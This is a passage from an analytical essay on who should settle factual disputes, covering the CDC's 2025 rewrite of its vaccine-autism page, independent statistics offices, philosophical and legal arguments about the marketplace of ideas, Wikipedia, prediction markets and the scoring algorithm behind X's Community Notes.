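A new holder's ruling is not necessarily hostile, and some of what the agency wrote was accurate. A 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But no study can rule out every possible effect, and researchers had already tested the main suspected causes, including the measles vaccine, a mercury-based preservative and the aluminium in some vaccines. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics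 said that more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people showed no link.

A Danish study of more than 1.2 million children found no association between aluminium and autism. The agency instead used its page to highlight a result from the study's supplementary material, a raised risk of one diagnosis among children born in certain years. The editor of the journal that published the study pointed out that its secondary analyses had made over 540 comparisons. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one comparison in twenty looks significant by chance when there is no real effect. Chance alone would therefore produce about 27 such results, and a reader shown only one of them can't tell that.

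Kennedy's department got around two safeguards against the change. One was a promise to Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, that the CDC would not remove its statements that vaccines do not cause autism. Cassidy had voted to confirm Kennedy after receiving it. The department kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but disowned it, adding an asterisk and a footnote explaining that the heading was still there only because of the agreement.

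The other safeguard was the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that the information they publish is objective and sound. The agency cited the Act as its reason for rewriting the page. Whoever holds the power next also inherits the accuracy requirement and decides what counts as accurate.

Kennedy's supporters would say the power was in the wrong hands before he took over. On its new page, the CDC said that health officials had spread the old statement "to prevent vaccine hesitancy", in effect accusing the previous holders of caring more about vaccination rates than about accuracy. The evidence does not support that account of the science, but anyone who believes it has the same reason as Kennedy's critics to keep the CDC from silencing people.

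Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2024 requiring platforms to remove posts that contradicted the CDC on vaccines. Many doctors would have welcomed it. From 19 November 2025, the same law could have required platforms to remove a paediatrician's post saying that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC's page still did real harm without such a law, since some parents presumably believed it. But the agency controlled only its own website, so doctors, journalists and Cassidy himself could publicly contradict it the next day, and they did.

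The dispute continued into 2026. Cassidy chaired the Senate committee that had to approve Erica Schwartz as the new CDC director. *Trump's CDC Nominee Praises Vaccines, Without Vowing Independence From RFK Jr* (HealthDay, 2026) reported that the previous director, Susan Monarez, had said Kennedy's side fired her after she refused to approve changes to vaccine recommendations. In July the health department edited the autism page to win Cassidy's support, adding that "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism", according to *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website* (Owermohle, 2026).

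The edited page kept its central claim, that studies had not ruled out a link, according to Mother Jones' *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (2026). Cassidy had called the edit a sign of good faith, but when a CNN interviewer asked him on 26 July whether it was a good-faith attempt to stop misinformation, he said, "It is not." Four days later he said that the administration had committed to further changes, according to Owermohle's *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote* (2026). He lost his party's primary in May, so he has limited time to hold the administration to that commitment.

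The Senate confirmed Schwartz in August. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Trump ordered a cut in the number of recommended childhood vaccines that month, although Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence that vaccines cause autism. In September the CDC declined to include Pennsylvania's first measles-related deaths in its national count, saying it could not tell whether measles had caused the deaths or only contributed to them. Pennsylvania could continue publishing its own figures. Public health professionals criticised the CDC's decision, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In first public appearance, new CDC director vows to rebuild trust* (2026) called it highly unusual.

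### Bodies that kept their independence

Other fact-finding bodies have lasted through changes of government without altering their findings to suit the new one. One example is the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics. In 2008, under a Labour government, its chair publicly criticised the prime minister's office for a selective release of knife-crime figures. In 2017, under the Conservatives, a later chair told the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, that his claim that Britain would regain £350 million a week by leaving the European Union was "a clear misuse of official statistics".

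This is partly because the 2007 law that created the Authority made it answerable to Parliament instead of to the ministers whose figures it checks. The Authority also has little power worth capturing, since it can embarrass a minister with a public letter but can't make anyone delete a statement.

The US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, has a similar arrangement. The leaders of the House and Senate choose its director, and the President cannot fire him. Republican leaders picked Keith Hall in 2015. In March 2017, when Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, his office estimated that their health care bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. Republicans complained about the estimate, but Hall stayed until his term ended.

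The Bureau of Labor Statistics does comparable work inside the executive branch, and its commissioner also has a fixed term. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, on the day the bureau published weak employment figures. This suggests that who can remove an official early matters more than whether the official has a fixed term. But the comparison covers only two offices, and Congress could have removed Hall if enough members had wanted to.

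Courts can also protect a body's past decisions. Independent Medical Alliance's *Court-Ordered Confusion* reports that in March 2026 a federal judge blocked Kennedy's revision of the childhood vaccine schedule and his appointments to the committee that advises on it. The group opposes current Covid vaccine advice and considers the result harmful. An appeals court heard the government's challenge on 6 October. The judge blocked formal decisions, and the autism page was not among them. The weaker power was therefore easier to misuse in one respect, because changing a web page takes no vote or hearing.

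### How far a handful of cases can go

These cases show that hostile handovers happen, even in old democracies, and they show some of the ways safeguards fail. But we can't estimate p from them, because a sample of famous cases makes handovers look more dangerous than they are. People remember the Sedition Act because it was a scandal, but few people write about the hundreds of statistical offices and food safety agencies that got a new minister and carried on as before.

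The cases also leave out most of B. A prosecution leaves a court record, but a falsehood that someone decided not to publish leaves no trace, so an arbiter's victims are easier to count than the people it helped. It is also hard to separate the effect of the power in each case from the character of the government that held it. Without the CDC's website, Kennedy might have found another way to spread doubts about vaccines, although he would have lacked the agency's name.

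A fair test would start with a list of every truth-setting body in a group of countries on a chosen date. Researchers would follow each body through every change of government and record which rulings changed without new evidence, then compare bodies that ministers can control with bodies they can't. That would give a rough estimate of p for each design. Estimating q would be harder, because it requires knowing what a hostile government would have done if the power had not already existed.

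## The case for institutions that settle facts

Every free country already has official arbiters of truth that few people want to abolish. A witness who lies under oath can go to prison, and a regulator may penalize a company that invents its profits, or its shareholders may sue. In the United States, a company can't sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved the wording of its label. That is a form of licensing, the power that Milton attacked. Defenders of institutions that settle facts cite examples like these and ask why the same reasoning should not extend to other harmful falsehoods.

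### Arbiters that people already accept

These arbiters have much narrower jobs than a general arbiter of truth. A drug label covers one product, and the labeling rules restrict the company that sells it. A doctor who thinks the label is wrong can publish an article explaining why, and the agency can't stop her.

A false statement alone is rarely enough for a penalty. Under US federal law, a witness commits perjury only if the false statement matters to the case and the witness did not believe it. Fraud requires an intent to deceive. American public officials who sue for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Courts in these cases judge honesty as well as truth, so people who make honest mistakes are usually not punished or held liable.

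Court rulings also leave outsiders free to disagree. In 1995 a criminal jury in Los Angeles acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury, which needed less proof, found him liable over the same deaths. The verdicts determined whether he went to prison and owed damages, but anyone could still say that either jury was wrong.

Singapore's falsehoods law lacks most of these limits, since a minister can order corrections of honest mistakes on almost any subject. So a person can accept perjury trials and drug labels and still oppose a law like Singapore's.

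Defenders can reply that these limits are a matter of degree and legislators have extended such powers before when a type of falsehood did enough damage. In *Free Speech, Fake News, and Democracy*, Goldman and Baker (2020) point out that the US Supreme Court has never treated the First Amendment as protecting all speech. The Court already makes an exception for defamation, and Goldman and Baker want to extend it to fake news and other campaign falsehoods.

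The market metaphor also fits badly with how governments treat real markets. According to *The Worst Test of Truth*, mail-fraud and securities law are based on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth, so regulators control information more tightly in markets than elsewhere. It is hard to see why public debate should be trusted to expose every other falsehood if share prices can't reliably expose false accounts.

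That comparison can also count against regulators. The economist Ronald Coase (1974) quoted a colleague's remark that free speech was "the only area where laissez-faire is still respectable", and saw no good reason to hold the markets for goods and for ideas to different standards. Anyone who thinks officials are too ignorant or self-interested to regulate ideas should therefore doubt that they regulate drugs and shares well. A partial answer is that an auditor can check whether a company received the money it reported, while many political claims can't be checked against any comparable record.

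### What a competitive market maximises

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox examined whether economic theory supports the marketplace argument. They tested the claim that people will possess more truth in total if only market forces regulate speech than if governments or non-market private bodies also regulate it.

Possessing a truth roughly means believing it, and belief comes in degrees. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (1999) gives the example of someone whose confidence in a claim rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. He measures truth instead of agreement because a consensus that the earth is flat would be no achievement.

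Goldman and Cox first looked for regulations that seem to leave people with truer beliefs, such as rules against false advertising. They admitted that most of their examples were debatable, then turned to what economists have proved about markets.

Under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches a point where nobody can be made better off, by their own standards, without making somebody else worse off. Such a market does not maximise the amount of any particular good. A perfectly competitive food market won't produce the healthiest diet, for example, because shoppers also care about taste and price.

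The same is true of news. Suppose an accurate newspaper costs $4 a month per reader to produce and a comforting one costs $1. A reader would pay up to $6 for the accurate paper and up to $5 for the comforting one. Competition pushes the price of each paper down to its cost, so the accurate paper would leave her $2 better off and the comforting one $4 better off. She buys the comforting paper, even though she values the accurate one more. The market has worked perfectly, and she believes more falsehoods than she would if only the accurate paper were on sale.

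Sparrow and Goodin (2001) conclude in *The Competition of Ideas* that even an ideal market would select for truth alone only if people wanted nothing else from their beliefs. If people also want reassurance, the market will supply some mixture of the two.

Goldman and Cox also considered the imperfections of real markets in speech. One is that buyers can't judge quality. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only a price based on average quality, so the owners of good cars stop selling and average quality falls. Ideas can be harder to judge than cars. The buyer of a bad car finds out when it breaks down, but someone who reads a false claim about a pesticide may never learn that it is false.

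People's false beliefs can also harm others. If parents wrongly conclude that a measles vaccine is dangerous, other people's children may catch measles. True information, meanwhile, benefits people who never paid for it. A newspaper can spend a year on an investigation that its rivals summarise within an hour, so newspapers carry out fewer investigations than readers as a whole would be willing to fund.

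The legal scholar Daniel Farber argued in defence of free speech that if the market already produces too little information, and politicians gain little from protecting it, courts should be especially reluctant to let governments suppress any. A market failure can therefore be a reason to subsidise speech instead of restricting it.

### When competition does reveal the truth

Economists have a theory of how self-interest can lead people to reveal the truth. Suppose ten sellers have cars with quality scores from 1 to 10. If they all stay silent, buyers will assume an average score of 5.5, so the seller of the best car will reveal its score. The average of the rest then falls to 5, which gives the seller of the second-best car a reason to reveal its score too. This continues until only the seller of the worst car is silent, and buyers can infer that its score is 1.

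Goldman and Cox note that the result holds only if buyers can verify what sellers disclose and somebody can punish lies. Otherwise, the owner of the worst car will claim a score of 10. The theory offers some of the best support for open competition, but it requires an existing institution, such as a court, that can rule on whether a seller lied.

They ended by comparing the marketplace of ideas with adversarial trials, in which each side presents its case to the same judge or jury. Jurors have to hear both sides, and each lawyer can question the other side's witnesses, whereas people following a public debate can ignore whatever they dislike. Trials have their own problems, including the advantage of the side that can afford better lawyers, but they show that claims can compete under strict rules.

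Trials also depend on a judge with no stake in the result. A minister who issues corrections in a dispute about the government's economic record is judging a case against their own government. Goldman and Cox acknowledged that the state is a suspect regulator of speech because it isn't always disinterested and may not be competent, but they added that this doesn't mean its regulation never helps. Trials are also slow and expensive, so they could cover only a tiny share of the claims people make each day.

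### Who gets heard

Law professor Stanley Ingber objected to the marketplace argument in *The Marketplace of Ideas: A Legitimizing Myth* (1984). He argued that open competition tends to protect the status quo because established groups have better access to mass audiences and people find familiar views more plausible.

Almost anyone can now publish to the whole world, and critics of the marketplace of ideas often complain that the truth gets lost in the volume. In *The liberal conception of free speech and its limits*, the philosopher Reiff (2024) observes that people can hide the truth by suppressing it or by burying it under so much false and irrelevant material that few people find it. He thinks burying it may work better.

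Cheap publishing has weakened Ingber's point about access, but attention is still scarce and wealthy people can buy more of it. An official arbiter would not obviously help. Groups rich enough to dominate the airwaves can also hire lobbyists, and officials are likely to share the established views that Ingber thought had an unfair advantage.

Sparrow and Goodin doubt that people trade ideas in a market. Sellers normally give up what they sell, but people who share an idea still have it. People can discuss the philosopher John Rawls's theories without paying a royalty, and it isn't clear what the price of a belief would be. They think the metaphor makes more sense if the people who promote ideas are competing for believers, who bring them influence and money. But this competition rewards whatever attracts believers, which can include smearing opponents.

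They suggest thinking of a garden instead of a marketplace. Some true ideas fail because the soil doesn't suit them or weeds crowd them out, and a gardener can sometimes help. Their examples include public funding for science, road safety campaigns, and laws against denying truths that a society treats as foundational, though only these laws silence anyone. They leave open who the gardener should be and admit that giving anyone the job may be dangerous.

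Defenders of free speech can give up the marketplace metaphor without losing much. Mill argued from human fallibility, not from the economics of perfect competition. FIRE, an American free-speech group, has published the reply that no serious advocate thinks free speech inevitably leads to truth.

### Would an arbiter do better?

A market's failure doesn't show that an official would do better. Sperry concedes nearly everything critics say about the market. He agrees that learning about a subject takes time, so people sensibly remain ignorant about most things, and that they enjoy believing what suits their own side. He draws partly on the economists Callais and Salter, who call the marketplace metaphor "grossly misleading" and say that true ideas in their own field have often lost out to convenience or bias. Sperry still opposes official arbiters because he thinks government failure is worse.

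His argument is stronger than a general complaint about bureaucrats, because the public ignorance and bias that seem to justify an arbiter also affect how people choose and supervise one. If voters can't tell whether a claim about vaccines is true, they will struggle to tell whether the official who rules on vaccines is any good. A reader who wants comforting news may also vote for a politician who promises to appoint an arbiter with comforting views.

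But Sperry goes too far when he writes that "the government only makes things worse". Like Milton's confidence in truth, this is an empirical claim, and laws against false company accounts are a plausible counterexample. Few investors would expect more accurate accounts if regulators stopped punishing false ones. Voters' defects also matter less for some institutions than for others, since voters don't choose which evidence a jury hears or decide whether a drug trial succeeded.

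The comparison therefore has to be between particular institutions and particular markets. An arbiter is most likely to do better than a market where ordinary people can't detect a falsehood but a specialist with access to the records can, and where someone without a stake in the answer can check the specialist's work. Company accounts fit this description far better than a claim that a president has ruined the economy.

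### Nobody can check everything

Another argument for institutions that settle facts starts from the premise that people can verify very little on their own. In *Democracy is not a truth machine*, Wells asks readers to imagine hearing that climate scientists have made a systematic mistake in the models that turn tree rings, ice cores and satellite readings into one temperature record. A non-scientist can't judge whether the claim is true or how much it would matter. Reading both sides won't help much, because each side uses methods that take years to learn.

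Mill expected people to understand the truth better by refuting errors. Wells replies that people would have to master large parts of several sciences to refute even one serious error about the climate, and would then face other errors. People who can't judge the arguments rely instead on whether a speaker seems trustworthy or appeals to their emotions. This helps explain why disputes about climate science often become disputes about hacked emails and who pays the researchers.

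If no one names authorities, people will still rely on somebody rather than think for themselves, and it may be a celebrity or a company with something to sell. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter makes this argument in *The Epistemology of the Internet and the Regulation of Speech in America* (2022). He defines an authority on a subject as someone whose word is more likely to lead people to true beliefs than their own efforts are. He thinks people also need help identifying these authorities, and that the internet has weakened the newspapers, broadcasters and other intermediaries that used to provide it.

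In *Facts and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer finds little evidence for Milton's belief that truth usually wins, and thinks the persistence of plain factual errors should embarrass people who rely on that belief.

Sperry agrees that people depend on experts, but disagrees about how to keep experts reliable. He cites the economist Roger Koppl, who blames many expert failures on rules that protect experts from competition, such as licensing and accreditation. He also cites Thomas Sowell's observation that intellectuals answer mainly to one another, so they may suffer little for a fashionable mistake. If they are right, giving a body official status could make it less accurate by removing the rivals who would expose its mistakes.

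Official status also makes a bad authority harder to recognise. Parents who reasonably trusted the CDC's website because they couldn't review the studies themselves had no easy way to know in November 2025 that the agency had stopped following the evidence. Wells accepts that universities and courts deserve trust only when they work properly, and wants democracies to insulate them from ordinary politics. But somebody has to notice when these institutions stop working, and outsiders can do so only if they are free to contradict them.

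Dependence on experts supports a weaker power than some defenders of these institutions want. In Wells's account, specialists report what they have found and the public decides what to make of it. That describes a power to publish findings, which people can rely on without anyone deleting competing claims.

### Limiting information to improve beliefs

Some defenders go further and argue that people can end up with truer beliefs if they hear less. In a 1991 article, Goldman used the term "epistemic paternalism" for limiting people's information for this purpose without asking them.

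His main example was the American courtroom. Under Rule 403 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a judge may keep relevant evidence from a jury if the risk of misleading or prejudicing the jurors substantially outweighs its value. An old burglary conviction is some evidence that a defendant committed a new burglary, but jurors may give it far too much weight. If so, they are more likely to reach the right verdict without knowing about it.

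Goldman thought the results of withholding information depend on how competent the controller is, what kind of audience it is protecting, and whether people can still get the information elsewhere, so he did not conclude that officials may withhold whatever they think will mislead people. Schools also limit information when they leave creationism out of biology lessons, but pupils can still read about it at home.

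The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij set stricter conditions in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013). A restriction is justified only if moral and other practical reasons don't count against it, and if the available evidence makes it highly likely that every person affected will form better beliefs than they would under the alternatives.

A ban on a broad class of claims would rarely meet the second condition. Even an arbiter that is usually right will silence some truths without knowing in advance which ones, and anyone who would have learned one of them could be worse off. A rule about what one jury hears in one trial is much more likely to meet the condition.

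In court, the lawyers on both sides also know what the judge excluded and can challenge the decision in a higher court. Most censorship lacks this safeguard. When a platform quietly hides a post, the people who would have objected may never learn that it existed. Jurors have also taken on a public duty to decide someone else's case, while readers are forming their own opinions and have not agreed to let anyone filter what they read.

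### Tests for regulating lies

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who has worked in two Democratic administrations, proposes a general test in his book *Liars* (2021). A false statement stays protected unless the government can show that it threatens serious harm that a less restrictive approach would not prevent. He asks whether the speaker was lying or honestly mistaken, how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it would come. A deliberate lie that will probably kill people next week therefore has little protection. Even so, he often prefers labels and corrections to bans.

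Sunstein's test would give Xavier Alvarez's boast about his medal much more protection than a claim about a fake cure for a deadly disease. But the test assumes the government already knows the statement is false. Early in an epidemic, the possible harm is severe and immediate, which favours regulation, but evidence is also scarcest then, so officials are more likely to be wrong. Sunstein's preference for milder measures reduces this danger but does not remove it.

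Reiff wants to stop harmful lies without abandoning liberal principles. He derives free speech from a right not to be treated arbitrarily by others. The right does not protect speech that creates a serious risk of such treatment, as hate speech does. For other falsehoods, he uses Rawls's "burdens of judgment", the reasons sensible people disagree: evidence is complicated, concepts are vague, and people's experiences differ.

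A false claim is protected if these burdens could explain why someone believes it, but a liberal government may act against a claim so implausible and unsupported that no reasonable person could believe it. His examples of unprotected claims include the stories that Hillary Clinton ran a paedophile ring from a Washington pizzeria and that nobody died in the Sandy Hook school shooting. A claim can fail this test however many people believe it, just as a court can find a driving habit negligent even if it is common.

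He would allow suppression only when it is the least restrictive measure likely to work, the claim is clearly unreasonable, and the threatened harm is severe. He would also require that the people affected be able to challenge the ruling. He accepts that mistakes will happen, but notes that nobody wants to abolish criminal trials because juries sometimes convict innocent people.

The comparison with trials leaves out how wrongful convictions come to light. Relatives, lawyers and journalists keep insisting, sometimes for decades, that the jury was wrong. A conviction leaves them free to do so, but a ban on a claim would silence its defenders.

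Reiff also wants platforms to stop unreasonable claims before they spread. That requires quick decisions, which are hard to combine with a high standard of proof and a fair hearing. As evidence that bans work, he cites a report that election misinformation fell by 73% after social media companies banned Donald Trump in January 2021. The figure measures what people posted, so it doesn't show whether anyone stopped believing that Trump had won. Twitter also removed more than 70,000 other accounts at about the same time, and the Capitol riot had just changed what people discussed.

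He gives the usual answer to the transfer argument, that authoritarian governments would suppress speech anyway. But one of the claims he thinks no one could reasonably believe is that vaccinating children raises their risk of autism, and the CDC now treats that question as open.

Laws against false campaign statements show how hard these tests can be to apply. Goldman and Baker report that more than a dozen US states had such laws, but that courts struck down Washington's and Minnesota's. Wisconsin's law covers only people who knowingly misrepresent a candidate or referendum, which seems close to the perjury and fraud laws that almost everyone accepts.

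Ohio had a similar law in 2010, when an anti-abortion group planned billboards accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". He had voted for President Obama's health care law, and people disagreed about whether its insurance subsidies amounted to public funding for abortion. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, and his lawyers threatened the billboard company, which refused to display the message. Less than three weeks before the election, a commission panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law. Driehaus lost his seat and withdrew the complaint, so the commission never ruled on whether the statement was false.

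## The case for dispersed and correctable judgement

People who take the middle view would leave a question like the one about the Ohio billboard to a process in which many people check each other's claims and anyone can reopen a conclusion. They would not let a single panel settle it.

### No final say and no personal authority

The journalist Jonathan Rauch gives the best-known version of this view in *The Constitution of Knowledge* (2018), an essay he later expanded into a book. He asks who can be trusted to settle questions of objective truth, and answers "no one in particular". He argues that since the scientific revolution, free societies have left the job to a loose network of scientists, journalists, judges and other professionals who look for each other's mistakes.

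The network depends on two rules, which Rauch (2021) calls "no final say and no personal authority" in the book's first chapter, *A Terrible Statement Unless He Gets Away with It*. The first means that every claim stays open to challenge, and the second that a claim has to stand up to checking no matter who makes it. The Washington Examiner's *How to seek truth* gives the example of Linus Pauling, whose Nobel Prize in chemistry did not exempt his wild claims about vitamin C from scrutiny.

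Rauch pictures a funnel into which millions of people put ideas. Critics test the ideas, and very few come out as accepted knowledge. Censoring what goes in is forbidden, but nobody has to publish, fund or teach an idea that fails the tests. He likes the marketplace metaphor but thinks it omits the institutions that do the testing. *Defending the Constitution of Knowledge*, an interview with Klutsey and Rauch, discusses the newsroom, where a reporter has to persuade an editor before a story runs. Reporters still get things wrong, and in 2017 CNN retracted a story about an ally of Donald Trump and forced out three journalists.

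The first rule doesn't require endless argument. Rauch says that a claim which has survived many different tests earns a strong presumption in its favour, so historians need not keep debating Holocaust deniers. People can also still make decisions under the rule, as court verdicts show.

This is a good answer to the fallibility argument, because it doesn't require wise or impartial judges. In a passage that Merion West quotes, Rauch writes that members of the network need different biases, "so that I see your mistakes and you see mine". It also partly answers the transfer argument, since a new government can't inherit the whole network. Kennedy gained control of the CDC's website in 2025, but not of the medical journals or the American Academy of Pediatrics.

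Having many judges helps only if they judge for themselves. Rauch describes a 1951 experiment in which seven actors gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and the one real subject then had to answer. Subjects agreed with the actors about a third of the time, and three quarters of them did so at least once. This is one reason he objects to campaigns in which people lose their jobs or friends for holding the wrong opinion. Such campaigns make many people give the same judgement, even without an official censor.

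A network can also abandon a true idea without any censor, as the ulcer researchers did. Ossification, the hardening of a past ruling so that new evidence no longer changes it, can therefore happen without an arbiter. Rauch concedes some truth in complaints about liberal bias in the press and about scientific results that other researchers can't reproduce. He wants the institutions to repair themselves, but that work would fall mostly to the people who let the problems develop.

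Two reviews raise objections of principle. City Journal points out that the method covers only checkable claims, which leaves out much of what people argue about. The Bulwark's *The Limits of Liberal Science* accuses Rauch of inconsistency, because he refuses to privilege any idea and then insists that his own rules are the only route to knowledge. Rauch openly privileges the rules. He thinks people can disagree about the facts as long as enough of them agree on how to test claims. Those who reject the tests can still speak, but they will not write the textbooks or receive the research grants, which they may reasonably regard as a loss.

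### Believing things for good reasons

Rauch describes how a society can produce knowledge. In *Free Speech and Justified True Belief*, the legal scholar Joseph Blocher (2019) argues that American free speech law should aim at knowledge, not just truth. He uses a traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, or true belief held for good reasons, though he notes that philosophers have found problems with it. If a prosecutor lies to convict a guilty defendant, the jurors' belief in the defendant's guilt is true, but a court may still throw out the verdict because it rests on lies.

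The distinction helps answer a question about the marketplace argument. If free speech is valuable because it leads to truth, why not let the government punish falsehoods it can identify with near certainty, such as Xavier Alvarez's lie about his medal? Blocher answers that "because the government said so" would top any list of bad reasons for believing something. In his view, a true belief is worth less if regulation produced it, so the law against lies like Alvarez's was wrong even if officials would never have misidentified a lie.

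That seems too strong. Figures from the national statistics office are quite a good reason to believe that layoffs fell, provided that the office uses sound methods and outsiders can check them. Blocher himself says that beliefs acquired through reliable practices could count as justified. His argument works better against suppression because, as Mill argued, people can rely on a belief only if others are free to contradict it.

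Someone also has to decide which reasons are good. Blocher doubts that open competition would identify them well, because justifications that are easy to acquire or that confirm people's biases could beat those that take more effort, such as years of professional training. He suggests it may be better to list desirable characteristics and find an institution that can apply them accurately and legitimately.

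But that institution would be another arbiter, ruling on methods instead of individual claims. It might decide that clinical trials are good evidence without deciding whether a particular drug works. This is probably safer in most cases, but a ruling on method can change many conclusions at once. The CDC reversed its position on vaccines and autism largely by demanding a standard of proof that no set of studies could meet.

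### Public debate and expert disciplines

In *The Unfortunate Consequences of a Misguided Free Speech Principle*, the law professor Robert Post (2024) argues that academic disciplines should settle questions of method. He thinks the marketplace of ideas poorly describes how people gain knowledge, and that the best test of truth is "the judgment of those trained to assess intellectual quality". Journals reject bad papers and universities refuse tenure to bad scholars, and Post thinks these penalties are part of what makes academic freedom worth having.

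Public debate has a different purpose, which is to form the public opinion that is supposed to control the government. People who are shut out of it have less reason to accept the results, so everyone may take part, however little they know. Post calls the sphere of public debate "democratic legitimation" and that of expert knowledge "democratic competence", as Skover and Collins note in *The Guardians of Knowledge in the Modern State*, their essay on an earlier book of his.

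A doctor may sincerely believe that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19. Post says that the profession may discipline her for practising medicine incompetently, however much her beliefs matter to her. On his account, she should still be free to defend the drug in a newspaper. Blocher would similarly apply the special rules for professional speech to what she tells her patients but not to what she tells the public.

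The distinction gives experts authority without letting them silence anyone outside their field, but experts can share a mistake for decades. Somebody also has to decide which groups count as disciplines, since homeopaths have journals and training courses too. Some speech belongs to both spheres. A health secretary who doubts vaccines is taking part in public debate, but when his department publishes those doubts as science, it claims the authority of a discipline whose standards it may not have met.

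### Wikipedia and prediction markets

Wikipedia turns Rauch's two rules into a working procedure. Its volunteer editors may add a claim only if a reliable published source supports it, and may not add original research, so they don't rule directly on what is true. When reliable sources disagree, the article should describe the main views in proportion to their prominence in those sources.

If two editors disagree, they argue on the article's discussion page and can invite others to join. They are supposed to reach a rough consensus based on the quality of the arguments, not a count of votes. The site keeps earlier versions of each article, so an editor can usually undo a bad change in seconds. Its elected arbitration committee deals mainly with editors' conduct and does not normally decide what an article should say.

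Wikipedia's most important rulings concern sources. In 2017, editors of the English edition agreed that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable and that articles should mostly stop citing it. Like a ruling on method, such a decision affects thousands of claims at once. The rules also lead Wikipedia to repeat experts' mistakes. If it had existed in 1970, it would have had to give little weight to the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and Barry Marshall could not have added his own results in the 1980s until someone else had published them.

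The price in a prediction market is always provisional, and traders with better information have a financial reason to correct it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment rises next year and nothing if it doesn't, and the current price is 60 cents. Ignoring fees and the wait for payment, traders can read this as a probability of about 60%. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects to make 15 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. If she is wrong, she loses money to the people who knew better.

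But somebody has to decide who won each bet. If the contract specifies the official unemployment figures, the market depends on a statistics office that it can't replace. The market also depends on clear wording. Traders who had bet on whether "a rising proportion" of Singapore's professionals would lose their jobs would have had the same argument as the minister and the opposition party.

Markets also work badly over long periods. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar received in 30 years is worth about 31 cents today. Unless the market pays interest, even a trader who is certain of being right has little reason to pay more than that, so the price will be far below the true probability.

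### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes, on the social media platform X, lets users write short notes that add context to posts and rate the notes that others have written. X doesn't simply publish the notes with the most support. It uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the rating that a user u is likely to give a note n:

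predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + (f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>)

Here μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i<sub>u</sub>, is higher for a lenient rater. The rater factor, f<sub>u</sub>, and the note factor, f<sub>n</sub>, are positions on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i<sub>n</sub>, is the support that remains after the algorithm accounts for leniency and people's tendency to like notes from their own side.

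X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and rates it unhelpful if the intercept is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings and stay hidden.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp and 20% to the other. Note A is rated helpful by 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority, while note B is rated helpful by 70% of each. Suppose also that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, that all raters are equally lenient, and that the majority is at +1 on the scale and the minority at −1. For note A, the formula must then give 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. The note factor is half the difference between these numbers, 0.4, and the rest of the formula, μ + i<sub>n</sub>, is their midpoint, 0.5. If μ is 0.2 across the platform, the note intercept, i<sub>n</sub>, is 0.3.

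| Note | Majority who like it | Minority who like it | Raw average | Midpoint of the two camps | Note intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.5 | 0.3 | Hidden |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.5 | Shown |

Note A would win a vote, but note B passes the threshold. The size of the majority makes no difference in this example. Even if everyone in the majority liked a note, it would still need the support of 20% of the minority.

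The result depends on where the zero on the scale falls. If the majority were at 0.4 and the minority at −1.6, the formula would predict exactly the same ratings, but the raw average would replace the midpoint in the table, and note A would score higher than note B. The algorithm chooses between such solutions by adding a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 for intercepts and only 0.03 for factors, so giving a high intercept to every note that only the majority likes adds a large penalty. This makes the first solution more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

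A setting that looks technical can therefore determine which notes the public sees. But X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check its decisions. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced the algorithm and matched X's own result for 99.7% of notes. Probably few ministries let outsiders check their rulings so thoroughly, although the check shows only that X followed its rule, not that the notes were true.

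### Delay, and Meta's change of policy

A system that waits for opponents to agree will be slow and will often publish nothing. Most notes that people write on X never appear under a post. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, observes that voting takes time and that the delay can greatly reduce a note's effect. Suppose people would share a false post 1,000 times if it had no note. If a note appears after 800 shares and halves the rest, it prevents 100 shares, or 10% of the total.

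In July 2025, X began a trial that lets AI programs write notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. This may produce drafts faster, but it doesn't make people from opposing camps agree any sooner. If the programs write far more notes than people can rate, notes could take longer to appear.

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes modelled on X's. He said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta used to show a post to fewer people after fact-checkers rated it false, but a note doesn't reduce a post's reach. Meta therefore changed who judges posts and also weakened the consequences of a judgement, so comparing misinformation before and after can't show on its own which change mattered.

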